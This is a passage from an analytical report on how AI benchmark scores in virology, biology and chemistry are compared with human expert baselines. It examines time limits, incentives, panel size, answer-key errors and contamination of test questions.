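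A model's score is comparable only with an expert baseline from the same questions, scored the same way. Comparing o3's 43.8% with OpenAI's 40% baseline would make it look as if the model barely beats virologists, and comparing a score on OpenAI's 350 questions with the 22.1% baseline would exaggerate the model's lead. The two baselines are also a good reason not to quote "virologists score 22%" as a general fact about virologists, because the figure comes from one group answering one set of questions, marked in one way.

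### Time and tools

The experts who took VCT could use the internet, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a short announcement of the results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) give more detail in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They are almost certainly describing the same baseline, since several of them work at SecureBio and their expert score for VCT is 22.2%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except LLMs and colleagues. The questions were select-all-that-apply, with four to ten statements each.

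These conditions are more generous than those of an ordinary exam, but they differ from how virologists normally troubleshoot. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's announcement of VCT recalls taking pictures of cells and gels to several colleagues during a PhD and asking each for advice. The test's rules prohibited this kind of consultation. VCT therefore compares a model with a virologist working alone, but in a real laboratory the best alternative to a model is often a conversation among three or four people.

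Internet access also helped the experts less than a reader might expect, because the team had already removed the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. This was a sensible way to make the test difficult, but it also removed some of the questions on which a search would have helped the experts most.

Experts must be barred from using LLMs, because otherwise the baseline would partly measure the models. If some experts broke the rule, their scores would probably rise and the model's lead would shrink, so undetected cheating cannot explain that lead. The *ABC-Bench* team still checked for cheating by taking automatic screenshots of the experts' screens and comparing their submissions with AI-written answers.

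The virologists might have scored higher with more time, but nobody appears to have repeated VCT with experts who had several hours per question. Zhang and colleagues gave ten people with no training in biology up to 90 minutes per VCT question and asked for their best guess every 30 minutes. Those limited to the internet averaged 5.1%, and across the study as a whole, the internet-only group's scores hardly rose with time. This result may not hold for virologists, because more time is of little help to people who don't know what to look for, and experts do know.

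In the same study, novices who could use LLMs scored 27.7% on VCT, compared with 22.2% for the experts, but the novices had three to six times as long per question. Extra time alone cannot account for their score, since the internet-only novices had just as long and did far worse. Even so, the statement that novices with LLMs "outperform experts" leaves out that the experts had to stop after half an hour.

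In a study from another field, the time limit determined whether AI agents or human experts scored higher. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, published RE-Bench, a set of seven research tasks in machine learning. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. Reporting only the two-hour result would have been accurate but would have misled many readers about who was better at the work.

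RE-Bench tested models from 2024, and the time limit at which experts overtake models has probably risen a lot since. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and that by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. The length of the cybersecurity tasks that models could complete doubled roughly every eight months, which would turn one hour into eight in two years. The experts' lead at eight hours in 2024 is therefore no evidence that they would still lead today. Experts and models can still gain from extra time at different rates, so a result at one time limit cannot show who would lead at another.

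Experts' scores can depend as much on the tools they are allowed as on the time they are given. In 2025 Microsoft published *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, which tested AI systems and physicians on difficult cases from a leading medical journal. Test-takers read a short description of a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, built on o3, diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, and the physicians 20%. But the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI tools, all of which they might use in practice. They were also generalists, who would normally refer a patient with a puzzling disease to a specialist.

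The missing resources probably wouldn't have raised the physicians' score from 20% to 80%, which would have matched the system's. But they could have raised it substantially, so the 60-point gap is a poor estimate of the difference between the system and a doctor at work. The study supports the claim that the system diagnoses these cases better than a generalist with no help.

The table lists the main conditions in four of these comparisons, including one that used an earlier set of questions from the UK AI Security Institute, described below.

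| Test | Time limit for experts | Help for experts |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 15 to 30 minutes per question | Anything except LLMs and colleagues |
| UK AI Security Institute's 2024 questions | 1 hour per question | Web search |
| *ABC-Bench* | 5 hours per task | No AI assistance |
| RE-Bench | Results compared at 2, 8 and 32 hours | Depends on the task |

### Pay and effort

An expert who could solve a problem may not bother to. The Institute once paid people a basic rate per answer plus a bonus for each correct one. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report that when a question looked too hard, some people entered a short wrong answer and moved on. This made financial sense for them, because spending half an hour on a question with a small chance of a bonus earns less than answering three easy questions in the same time.

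The expert baseline falls by the share of questions that experts abandon but would have solved. If they abandon a fifth of the questions and would have solved a quarter of those, it falls by five percentage points. That would account for a small part of a 23-point lead, but most of a six-point lead like the one in SciPredict.

Other ways of paying have their own problems. *ABC-Bench* paid $200 for each finished task, with a limit of five hours. This rewarded speed, since someone who finished in two hours earned $100 an hour and someone who used all five earned $40. Zhang and colleagues paid most of their novices by the hour with no bonus. They argue that this left little reason to cheat, but it also gave those novices little financial reason to keep trying hard late in a long set of questions.

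Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend working with people the evaluators know well, and asking colleagues to find ways to earn the money without doing the work. The Institute already calculates a model's score both as a share of all questions and as a share of those it attempted. With little extra work, evaluators could do the same for experts, counting very short answers as abandoned, so that readers could see how much of the gap came from people who had stopped trying.

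Models can also fail to answer for reasons unrelated to ability, most often because their developers trained them to refuse questions that seem dangerous. *ABC-Bench* corrects its model scores for refusals, while Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as zero on one long virology task. An evaluator who removes a model's refusals but keeps an expert's abandoned answers is comparing roughly what the model can do with what the expert happened to do.

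The way the Institute prepares the models creates a similar imbalance. Its staff try out different prompts and tools for each model on a separate set of practice questions, then use the best combination on the real test. They do this to find the most that a skilled user could get from the model, which makes sense for an organisation that studies risk. Equivalent preparation for the experts would let them practise on similar questions, see the marking guidance for those questions and choose their own working methods. The marking is more even-handed, because the Institute typically collects five answers per question from the model and averages the marks instead of counting only the best answer.

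### The Institute's biology and chemistry questions

The UK AI Security Institute has a biology set and a chemistry set, each with more than 280 questions covering experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. On the biology set, the best model scored 61%, about 23 points above the expert baseline of 38%. The expert baseline on the chemistry set is 48%.

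The Institute describes its panel in two slightly different ways. In the main text of its report, the experts are people with PhDs in relevant topics. A chart caption adds "equivalent professionals", such as people with four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that background may know a great deal about regulation and risk but never have run a gel, and most readers would not expect such a person to count as an expert on why a PCR failed.

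The Institute does not say how many policy professionals took part, but we can estimate how much they could have affected the result. Suppose they gave a fifth of the answers and scored 20%. For the whole panel to average 38%, the scientists must have scored 42.5%, which reduces the model's lead from 23 points to 18.5. For the scientists to have matched the model's 61%, the policy professionals would need to have given about 56% of all the answers if they scored 20%, or about 38% if they scored zero. The wide definition of "expert" may therefore have inflated the gap by a few points, but it is very unlikely to account for all of it.

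Specialty matching is a more serious concern. The Institute describes its experts' doctorates as relevant, but it does not report matching questions to each expert's specialty, as SecureBio did. Biology is far broader than virology, so a specialist in bacterial genetics may have had to answer questions about mammalian cell culture. If so, the 38% partly measures how biologists do outside their own area. The VCT result suggests that models can outperform experts even after matching, but it covers a different test and a narrower field, so the effect of matching on the Institute's 23-point gap is unknown.

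In 2024 the Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute (AISI), described its testing conditions in more detail. AISI (2024) tested five models on more than 600 earlier biology and chemistry questions. The experts had PhDs or relevant work experience, knew the question format, could search the web and had up to an hour per question. These conditions are better than most panels get, and most of the models did about as well as the experts. Conditions for the newer questions may be similar, but the later report does not repeat these details.

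An hour is also less time than it seems, because the test-taker has to write the answer. Responses to the Institute's questions are usually 100 to 400 words long. At 250 words each, 280 answers come to 70,000 words, about the length of a book. A model can easily write that much, but a person has a strong reason to keep answers short and may leave out a detail that the marking guidance requires.

The two baselines also show how much an expert score can change when only the questions differ. On the troubleshooting questions alone, biology experts scored 44% instead of 38%, and chemistry experts scored 38% instead of 48%, so the biology experts scored higher than the chemistry experts rather than lower.

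Images seem to have helped experts stay ahead of models for longer. The Institute first saw a model beat experts at written troubleshooting in mid-2024, but did not see this on troubleshooting tasks with images, such as a photograph of colonies in a petri dish, until mid-2025. Scientists spend much of their working time looking at things, so a test that describes the dish in text instead of showing it removes information they are practised at using. By 2025, though, the best models were ahead on both kinds of task.

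### Speed and breadth as real advantages

Defenders of these comparisons can reply that many of the conditions described above are not faults. The Institute notes that a model can write a detailed laboratory protocol in seconds, while an expert needs several hours. If experts need three hours to match what a model does in seconds, a test with a short time limit measures a real difference in speed that giving them three hours would hide.

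SecureBio also replies that models have absorbed material from across the whole field, so using one resembles talking to hundreds of specialists. No virologist has that range. On this view, a test that keeps each expert within a specialty favors the humans, because the problems experts face in practice are not limited to their specialties.

Models are fast and cover many fields, which supports some important claims. A small laboratory with no virologist nearby may well get better advice from a model than from anyone it could reach that day. Someone with fifty short questions from ten different fields will probably do better with a model than with any one expert. Speed and breadth also matter for misuse, since a model is available at any hour to people who have no specialist to ask.

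Neither advantage shows that a model understands a specialty better than the specialists do. On a test with equal numbers of questions from ten fields, experts who each score 60% in their own field and 10% in each of the other nine would average 15%. A model that scores 44% in every field would beat each of them by 29 points. But if each question went to an expert in its field, the experts as a group would score 60% and beat the model by 16 points.

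The experts in VCT answered questions in their own areas and o3 still beat 94% of them, so breadth alone cannot explain its lead. On a test that doesn't match questions to each expert's area, a model's lead may come mostly from breadth, and a careful claim would be that the model answers a wide range of questions better than one scientist can.

How much speed matters depends on the task. The student with the blank gel will need most of an afternoon to repeat the PCR, so getting advice in ten seconds instead of twenty minutes saves almost no time if it leads to the wrong repeat experiment. A colleague who thinks about the problem overnight and gets it right is the better choice. For a company that has to check a thousand protocols by Friday, the faster answers are the better choice. VCT supports the claim that o3 gave better answers than most virologists who worked alone for up to half an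 hour, but it does not show that o3 would beat the same virologists if they had a day and could ask their colleagues.

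## Checking the size of the expert panel and the quality of the answer key

A result like VCT's depends on two groups of experts. One group takes the test, and its average score becomes the expert baseline. The other writes and validates the answer key. News reports often confuse the two. If too few experts take the test, the baseline is imprecise. If the validators are too few or too hurried, the key contains wrong answers, which can change both the model's score and the experts'. VCT's 68 contributors belong to the second group, so their number doesn't show how precise the 22.1% baseline is.

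### How far off a small panel can be

Imagine that 19 experts take a troubleshooting test and average 40%. Their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, which means that roughly two-thirds of them score between 25% and 55%. The standard error of their average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the panel size:

15/√19 ≈ 3.4 points

For a panel this small, a 95% interval extends about 2.1 standard errors in each direction, or ±7 points, so the average for all experts of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 47%. Halving the interval would take about four times as many people.

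| Experts on the panel | 95% interval, if scores have a standard deviation of 15 points |
|---|---|
| 5 | ±19 points |
| 10 | ±11 points |
| 19 | ±7 points |
| 50 | ±4 points |
| 100 | ±3 points |

Whether this matters depends on the size of the model's lead. With this spread, sampling error could explain the 23-point lead on the UK AI Security Institute's biology questions only if the panel had four people or fewer. But a panel of 19 would be too small to confirm a six-point lead like the one in SciPredict. Two panels of ten could also easily differ by 12 points by chance, which is the difference between the published expert baselines of 42% and 54% for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols.

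The formula treats the panel as a random draw from some population of experts. Real panels are made up of people who answered an email or stopped at a recruiting table at a conference, then accepted the fee. If the busiest and best virologists declined, the baseline is too low, and a confidence interval does not show by how much.

Comparisons with individual experts are less reliable when each expert answers only some of the questions, as in VCT. An expert who would get half of a long test right has about a 17% chance of getting three or fewer out of ten right, depending on which questions they happen to be given. So some experts whom a model beats on a short subset are ones it would not beat on a longer one, and the reverse also happens.

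The choice of questions also adds error. Suppose all 19 experts answer the same 30 questions from a test of 300, and the questions vary in difficulty with a standard deviation of 25 points. The random choice of those 30 adds a standard error of 25/√30, or 4.6 points. Combining this with the 3.4 points from the choice of experts gives a total standard error of √(3.4² + 4.6²), or 5.7 points, which widens the interval from ±7 to about ±11. Much of the extra error cancels if the researchers score the model on the same 30 questions, but not if they use its score on all 300.

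Nineteen chemists answered a subset of the more than 2,700 questions in ChemBench, a chemistry test, and the best models outscored the best of them on average. Beating the top scorer is more impressive than beating the average, but the top scorer in a group of 19 need not be an exceptional chemist. If the 19 were a random draw, a twentieth chemist drawn the same way would have a 1 in 20 chance of outscoring all of them. A model that beats all 19 could still be worse than up to about 15% of such chemists, because a panel of 19 would include none of the top 15% nearly 5% of the time (0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.046).

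### One expert or several

All of these baselines describe individuals. A consensus baseline is the score of several experts who pool their answers, and it is usually higher. Take questions with two options and experts who are each right 60% of the time, with independent mistakes. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%

A majority vote of nine experts is right about 73% of the time, compared with 60% for the typical expert. A model that scores 70% would beat the typical expert but lose to the vote.

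It is a big assumption that experts' errors are independent. If everyone in a field has learned the same wrong answer to a fifth of the questions, a panel of any size will score at most 80%. Even with independent errors, voting lowers accuracy on two-option questions when individuals are usually wrong. If each expert is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

When a question has many possible answers, however, a panel of people who are usually wrong can still do well if they make different mistakes. This may apply to VCT, because there are many ways to get a select-all-that-apply question wrong. If every virologist had a 22% chance of getting each question right and no two made the same mistake, the most common answer among five virologists would be right about 39% of the time (breaking ties at random). With six, it would be right about 46% of the time,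 slightly above o3's score of 43.8%. Real virologists trained on similar protocols surely share some mistakes, so it would probably take more than six to outscore o3. Still, o3's 20-point lead over individuals is compatible with a modest lead, or none, over a group.

SecureBio says the answer to each question in its VCT is the consensus of a few virologists, so the test measures how well someone can identify that consensus. Individual virologists were worse at this than SecureBio had expected, and leading models were surprisingly good at it. SecureBio infers that the models' training data represents expert consensus well, and describes the result as "the wisdom of the crowd" working through the models.

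This explanation is plausible, and it changes what the gap means. A model that reproduces what a good group would say is useful to a student with a failed experiment, who would otherwise have to find the group. But it would be misleading to say that such a model understands virology better than virologists do, because the group it draws on is made up of virologists. A cheap test would be to compare the model with three or five virologists who answer together. If the model's advantage comes from pooling, it should shrink sharply.

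The answer key may instead reflect how a few laboratories happen to work. A virologist trained elsewhere might then lose the point for choosing a different next step that works just as well. The experts' wrong answers could help to show whether the experts lacked the knowledge or the key is too narrow. If the answers are scattered across many options, the experts probably didn't know, but if most of the experts chose the same "wrong" option, someone should check the key.

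### Where GPQA's expert figures come from

GPQA's expert figures are confusing in large part because the same people validated the answer key and set the expert baseline. A specialist in biology, physics or chemistry wrote each four-option question. Two other specialists in the same field then answered it, and the writer could revise it after the first one commented. Three skilled people from other fields also tried it with unrestricted web access, spending more than half an hour per question on average. The project cost about $120,000. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, credits this expensive cross-checking for the test lasting as long as it did. He dates its saturation to the winter of 2025, two years after its release.

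The questions come in three nested sets. *What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?* lists 546 questions in the extended set, 448 in the main set and 198 in the Diamond set. People cite at least four different expert scores.

| Expert score | Questions | Who answered | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Extended set | The validators | Their answers as given |
| 74% | Extended set | The validators | Credit for answers they later recognised as their own mistakes |
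| 81% | Diamond | The validators | Their answers as given, on questions selected partly because validators got them right |
| About 70% | Diamond | PhD holders recruited by OpenAI | A fresh panel's answers |

Secondary accounts mix these up. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a widely used leaderboard page, reports the 65% as the score on Diamond. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports it as the score on the main set, and describes the 74% as the score after discounting questions that the experts identified as flawed.

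The arithmetic suggests that the 74% figure counts the experts' acknowledged mistakes as correct answers, rather than excluding bad questions. The validators disagreed with the question writers on 35% of the questions, and in a quarter of those cases they later acknowledged a mistake. Adding those cases, about 9% of all questions, to the 65% on which they agreed gives 74%. The figure therefore estimates how often experts agree with the answer key on reflection. It is too generous as a baseline, because models' scores get no similar correction for careless mistakes.

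Accounts also conflict on how a question got into Diamond. According to Zollicoffer and colleagues, both expert validators had to answer it correctly while most of the non-experts got it wrong. Under a looser version of the rule, a question also qualified if one validator was right and the other had made a demonstrable mistake. The 81% figure fits only the looser rule, because the strict one would guarantee the validators a score of 100% on Diamond. They would score 81% if both were right on 62% of the questions and one was right on the other 38%.

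Either rule inflates the validators' score, because it keeps the questions on which they happened to do well. Suppose experts have a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 40% chance on the other half, for an average of 65%. If researchers keep only the questions that two validators both got right, the validators score 100% on those questions. This filter keeps 81% of the easier questions (0.9²) and 16% of the harder ones (0.4²), so a new expert would score about 82% on the remaining set. Of the validators' 35-point rise, 17 points come from the set being easier and 18 from their luck.

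OpenAI's panel is the closest available to a group of fresh experts, and it scored 70%, 11 points below the validators' 81%. Selection would produce such a drop, though the two groups may also have differed in skill, pay or specialty. The 70% is the best available baseline for Diamond. With the spread assumed earlier, a panel of ten would give it an interval of about ±11 points, less than half of GPT-6 Astra's 26-point lead. The model also leads the inflated 81% by 15 points.

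### How wrong answers get into the key

The best-documented answer-key problems are in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions organised by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes two rules that turned out to matter. A question qualified only if leading models failed it, and reviewers did not have to verify its full rationale if that would take more than five minutes.

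The first rule makes the test hard, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of these questions correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and models fail 95% of those but only 20% of the sound questions. About 48 wrongly keyed questions and 190 sound ones remain, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 20%. The reviewers were responsible for catching these errors but had little time.

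FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, used one of its agents and some independent specialists to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Published research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

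One of the disputed questions asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter, and the answer marked correct was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have only ever made a few atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that published tables of terrestrial noble gases leave it out. A chemist who knew these facts could therefore give a different answer and be marked wrong.

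HLE's organisers, Phan and colleagues, responded with their own review, which put expert disagreement at 15.4% overall and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many objections it takes to call an answer wrong. A single objection is a low threshold, because if each of three reviewers mistakenly objects to 5% of sound answers, 14% of them will get at least one objection.

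*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) is the largest audit and came from Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. Outside specialists judged each question and answer, and the team ran leading models eight times on each question to see whether they reproduced the official answer. The team's own experts made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. The other 689 remained uncertain, often because the specialists disagreed or the question needed expertise that the team lacked.

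The 73% may include HLE questions whose answers were correct, because a revision could fix an ambiguous question, a missing assumption or bad notation, and "uncertain" only means unresolved. The change in scores gives a better idea of how serious the errors were. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points overall on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they made up between a sixth and a third of the test, which is consistent with the other two audits.

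GPQA Diamond's filter, by contrast, tends to remove wrong keys, because a wrong key can survive only if validators independently choose the same wrong answer. Suppose 15% of the original keys were wrong and validators picked the wrongly keyed option only by chance, a quarter of the time. Under the strict rule, about 2% of the keys in the filtered set would be wrong. If validators shared the writer's misconception half of the time, about 8% would be wrong.

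Current scores suggest that the true share of wrong keys is towards the low end. Artificial Analysis gives the top score on Diamond as 96.3%, which means that model's answers differ from the key on only about seven questions. If 8% of the keys were wrong, or 16 questions, the model would have to match the wrong answer on at least nine of them. That could happen if it makes the same mistakes as the validators or was trained on the answers. Otherwise, wrong keys are too rare on Diamond to account for much of the gap.

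### Who loses when the key is wrong

A wrong key hurts whoever knows the right answer and helps whoever shares the mistake. If a share *e* of the keys is wrong, correcting them changes a test-taker's score by

e × (a − b)

where *a* is how often the test-taker gives the truly correct answer to those questions, and *b* is how often the test-taker gives the wrong answer in the key. The table applies this to a test on which a tenth of the keys are wrong.

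| Case | Model's *a* and *b* | Experts' *a* and *b* | Effect of correcting the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows better than the key | 90%, 5% | 50%, 30% | Model +8.5 points, experts +2, so the gap grows by 6.5 |
| The model repeats the key's mistake | 10%, 80% | 60%, 20% | Model −7 points, experts +4, so the gap shrinks by 11 |

HLE contains an apparent example of the second case. For one question, the answer key gives one hour as the time a single-dose ampoule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the relevant US standard as allowing an hour for vials but requiring immediate use for ampoules. They identified a set of online slides as the likely source of the error and noted that AI research tools often repeat it. A model that repeats the slides' answer would score higher on this question than a pharmacist who knows the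 standard.

The first case seems to be more common for strong models, judging by what happens to their scores after an audit. Scores rose on HLE, and Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* relays an announcement by Epoch AI that corrections to its hard mathematics benchmark also raised scores, while leaving the ranking of models broadly the same. Corrections can also change the ranking. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, were invalid, and that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second after the correction. A few bad questions can change the order this much when many models score close to the maximum.

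None of these audits gave corrected scores for human experts, so a reader should not add a model's 10-point gain to its lead. To find the corrected gap, researchers would have to re-mark the experts' old answers with the new key, which would take little work if they kept the answers.

### When models know more than the validators

Expert validation of an answer key works best while the experts still outperform the models. On GPQA's full set, experts agreed with the key on 74% of questions after reflection, so up to 26% may be ambiguous or wrong. A model that scores 70% on that set is probably answering sound questions well. If a model's score rises from 80% to 90%, however, it may partly be getting better at predicting which mistakes question writers make, which is not the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

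VCT may be nearing this point. SecureBio mentions a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and says these raised the question of how to measure progress once expert knowledge "stops being a reliable yardstick". But the models may have disagreed either because they were all right or because they had all learned the same error from similar training data.

Statistics can at least indicate where to look. Truong and colleagues start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that one number really captures ability, then the chance that test-taker *i* answers question *j* correctly is

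P = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

where θ is ability, z is the difficulty of the question, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It follows that better models should do better on every question. A question that strong models miss more often than weak ones breaks this pattern, and the method flags it for an expert to inspect. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions turned out to be flawed.

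The method can flag a good question about an unusual specialty, because answering it takes knowledge that the rest of the test doesn't require. It will also miss a wrong answer in the key if every model gives that same answer, because the pattern then looks normal. Expert test-takers would help catch these errors, since a question is worth rechecking if models nearly always get it "right" and specialists in the exact technique it covers nearly always get it "wrong".

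Models can also help check the questions. The Stanford AI Lab describes a first pass in which a strong model receives the question, the official answer and several responses, then judges whether the question is valid and gives a short reason for experts to review. This works particularly well on saturated tests, where the model is good enough to spot ambiguous questions and wrong answers.

Using a model to help check the answer key can bias a comparison with human experts in the model's favour. If reviewers look only at the questions a model disputes, their corrections can only raise that model's score, and errors that favour the model stay in the key. Reviewers who have read the model's fluent explanation may also be too quick to accept it. Zhai and colleagues used models both to check answers and to suggest repairs, so some of the 7 to 10 points may reflect this bias, even though experts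 made the final decisions. A fairer review would mix disputed questions with an equal number of undisputed ones, include questions that human experts disputed, and hide who gave which answer.

Another option is to stop using expert opinion as the answer key. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests setting tasks that no human has managed but whose answers software can check, such as some unsolved mathematics problems. No software can determine why a gel came out blank, but a laboratory that changed one thing at a time until the band appeared has a record of what fixed the problem. That record could serve as the key even if most specialists would have guessed something else.

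## Checking whether the model had seen the test

Even when the answer key is correct, a high score shows ability only if the model had to work out the answers. Contamination can give the model some of the answers. How much this widens the gap between the model and the experts depends on how the model got the answers and what the experts could look up.

### Three routes to an answer

The test's questions and answers may be in the model's training data. Developers train models on text from much of the public web, and benchmark authors often post their questions there for other researchers to use. Other people then copy the questions to forums, exam-preparation sites and code repositories. These copies help the model but hardly ever the experts. A virologist with a search engine and half an hour could find a leaked copy, but she is more likely to be looking for papers about her cell line.

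The source paper may be in the training data even if the question is not. If a question is about a finding published in 2022, a model trained in 2024 may well have been trained on the paper. An expert with internet access can find the same paper, so the model's advantage is smaller than it would be over an expert working from memory. Whether this is a fault depends on the claim. Remembering the literature makes a scientist better at diagnosing a blank gel, and a model deserves the same credit for it. But if the claim is that a model can predict the results of experiments, questions about results in its training data don't test that ability.

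A model with a search tool may also find the answer during the test. Experts with internet access can search the same web, but a model can open dozens of pages in the time a person needs to open a few.

A short calculation shows how much contamination it would take to explain a lead. Suppose a model would score *s* on questions it had never met, and exposure gives it the answers to a share *c* of the test. It would have got some of those right anyway, so its score rises by

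c × (1 − s)

If contamination explained the whole 26-point lead on GPQA Diamond, the model's true score would be 70% and *c* would be 0.26/0.30, or 87%. The model would need to have retained the answers to about 172 of the 198 questions. Far less contamination would explain the six-point lead on SciPredict. If the model's true score were 20%, exposure to 7.5% of the test, or about 30 questions, would be enough.

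### How much contamination researchers have found

Search is the easiest route to measure because it leaves a record. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) logged the pages that three versions of Sonar, a commercial search agent, retrieved while taking public benchmarks. On about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. On GPQA, the figure was 1.9% to 4.2%, depending on the agent.

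When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Few questions were affected, so the score on the whole test fell by about half a point. On GPQA, scores barely changed whether the agents could search freely, search only pages from before the test's release, or not search at all, so leaks through search can't explain a large lead on GPQA. The result is weaker evidence about whether a model saw the questions in training, because a model that had memorised GPQA would also gain nothing from searching.

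In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked beyond Hugging Face and used a language model to judge whether each retrieved page contained the answer. The table gives the results for their main agent, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, with percentages calculated from their counts.

| Test | Questions | Share on which the agent found the answer |
|---|---|---|
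| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biomedical subset | 149 | 2% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 1% |

MedMCQA is an older test, and many websites have copied its questions. The agent scored about 95% on questions whose answers it found online and 85% on the rest. If the two groups were equally hard, finding those answers raised its overall score by about two and a half points.

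Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4% on a subset of Humanity's Last Exam. That figure seems to be the difference between the agent's score of 24.8% on all 149 questions and its score of 20.8% on the 77 for which a search returned no benchmark-related link. But the two sets differ, and one may be easier. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, so copying could have added two points at most.

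A high rate of leakage can also have only a small effect on the score. Gemini Deep Research, Google's research agent, visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so all its searching, including those pages, added only two points. A reader needs both the leakage rate and the two-point difference to judge how exposed the test is and whether to dismiss the score.

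The training route is harder to measure because most leading developers don't publish their training data. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* searches open collections of web text for benchmark questions, which shows what a developer could have picked up but not what a particular model learned. Another approach is to test what a model knows without its tools. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of web searching, without web access. Some of those answers may come from leaked questions and others from facts the model learned from ordinary training.

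### Defences and their limits

Keeping the questions private is the most direct defence. The UK AI Security Institute does this with its biology set, and the 350 virology questions that OpenAI used were also unpublished. But outsiders then can't look for wrong answers in the key or clues in the options, so they have to trust the test's owner on the checks in the earlier sections. Every evaluation on a company's own servers also gives that company a copy of the questions. And a private question can still be based on a published paper, so some test designers use unpublished laboratory protocols instead.

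Authors who do publish their questions can add a marker string, a long random code that appears in every copy of the file. Developers can then search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. Anyone can ask a finished model to complete the code, and a model that succeeds has almost certainly trained on a document containing it. A model that fails may still have seen the questions, because a developer may have removed the code but kept the questions, and someone who pastes a single question into a forum is unlikely to include the code.

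Splitting questions by publication date helps guard against models having read the source papers during training. Sehwag and colleagues built SciPredict only from studies published after 31 March 2025 and switched off web search, so that the models they tested would not have seen the results. A date split can fail if a study's results appeared in a preprint or conference talk months earlier. It also becomes less useful for newer models, because one trained in 2026 may have read every paper in SciPredict. A high score from such a model would mean much less than the original results.

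Rewording a question or changing its numbers can expose a model that has memorized the exact wording, but not one that has learned the underlying fact. Rewording can also make a question harder by accident, so experts need to take the new version too. Otherwise, a drop in the model's score could come from either memorization of the original wording or the added difficulty.

Another check is to look at questions where the answer key is known to be wrong. If a model keeps giving the key's wrong answers when specialists don't, it may have trained on the key. Or it may have picked up the mistake from the same source as the question writer, as probably happened with the ampoule question in Humanity's Last Exam.

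For tests with web access, evaluators can block websites and review what the model did. OpenAI filtered out results from a list of sites, ran a classifier over the browsing records to flag possible cheating, and had staff read every flagged record. This is a good procedure, but a block list covers only the sites someone thought of. Han and colleagues found that blocking Hugging Face lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam only modestly, and they suspect that other sites hold much of the leaked material. Automated review also misses cases. On Medbullets, Wang and colleagues' method caught 83% of the leaks that human reviewers found. Outsiders often can't review the records, because commercial research agents tend to return a summary and some links instead of the full search history.

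### BrainBench and its checks

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) is a useful example because it reports several tests for contamination. Its benchmark, BrainBench, uses 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each one, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. The test-taker had to pick the real abstract, so guessing would score 50%.

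Fifteen models averaged 81.4%, while 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Counting only the fifth of answers with the highest self-rated expertise raised the neuroscientists' score to 66.2%, but that fifth includes ratings as low as around 50 out of 100. The neuroscientists had ten years' experience on average, but 69 of them were doctoral or predoctoral students. Specialists judging abstracts from their own narrow fields might have scored higher than 66.2%.

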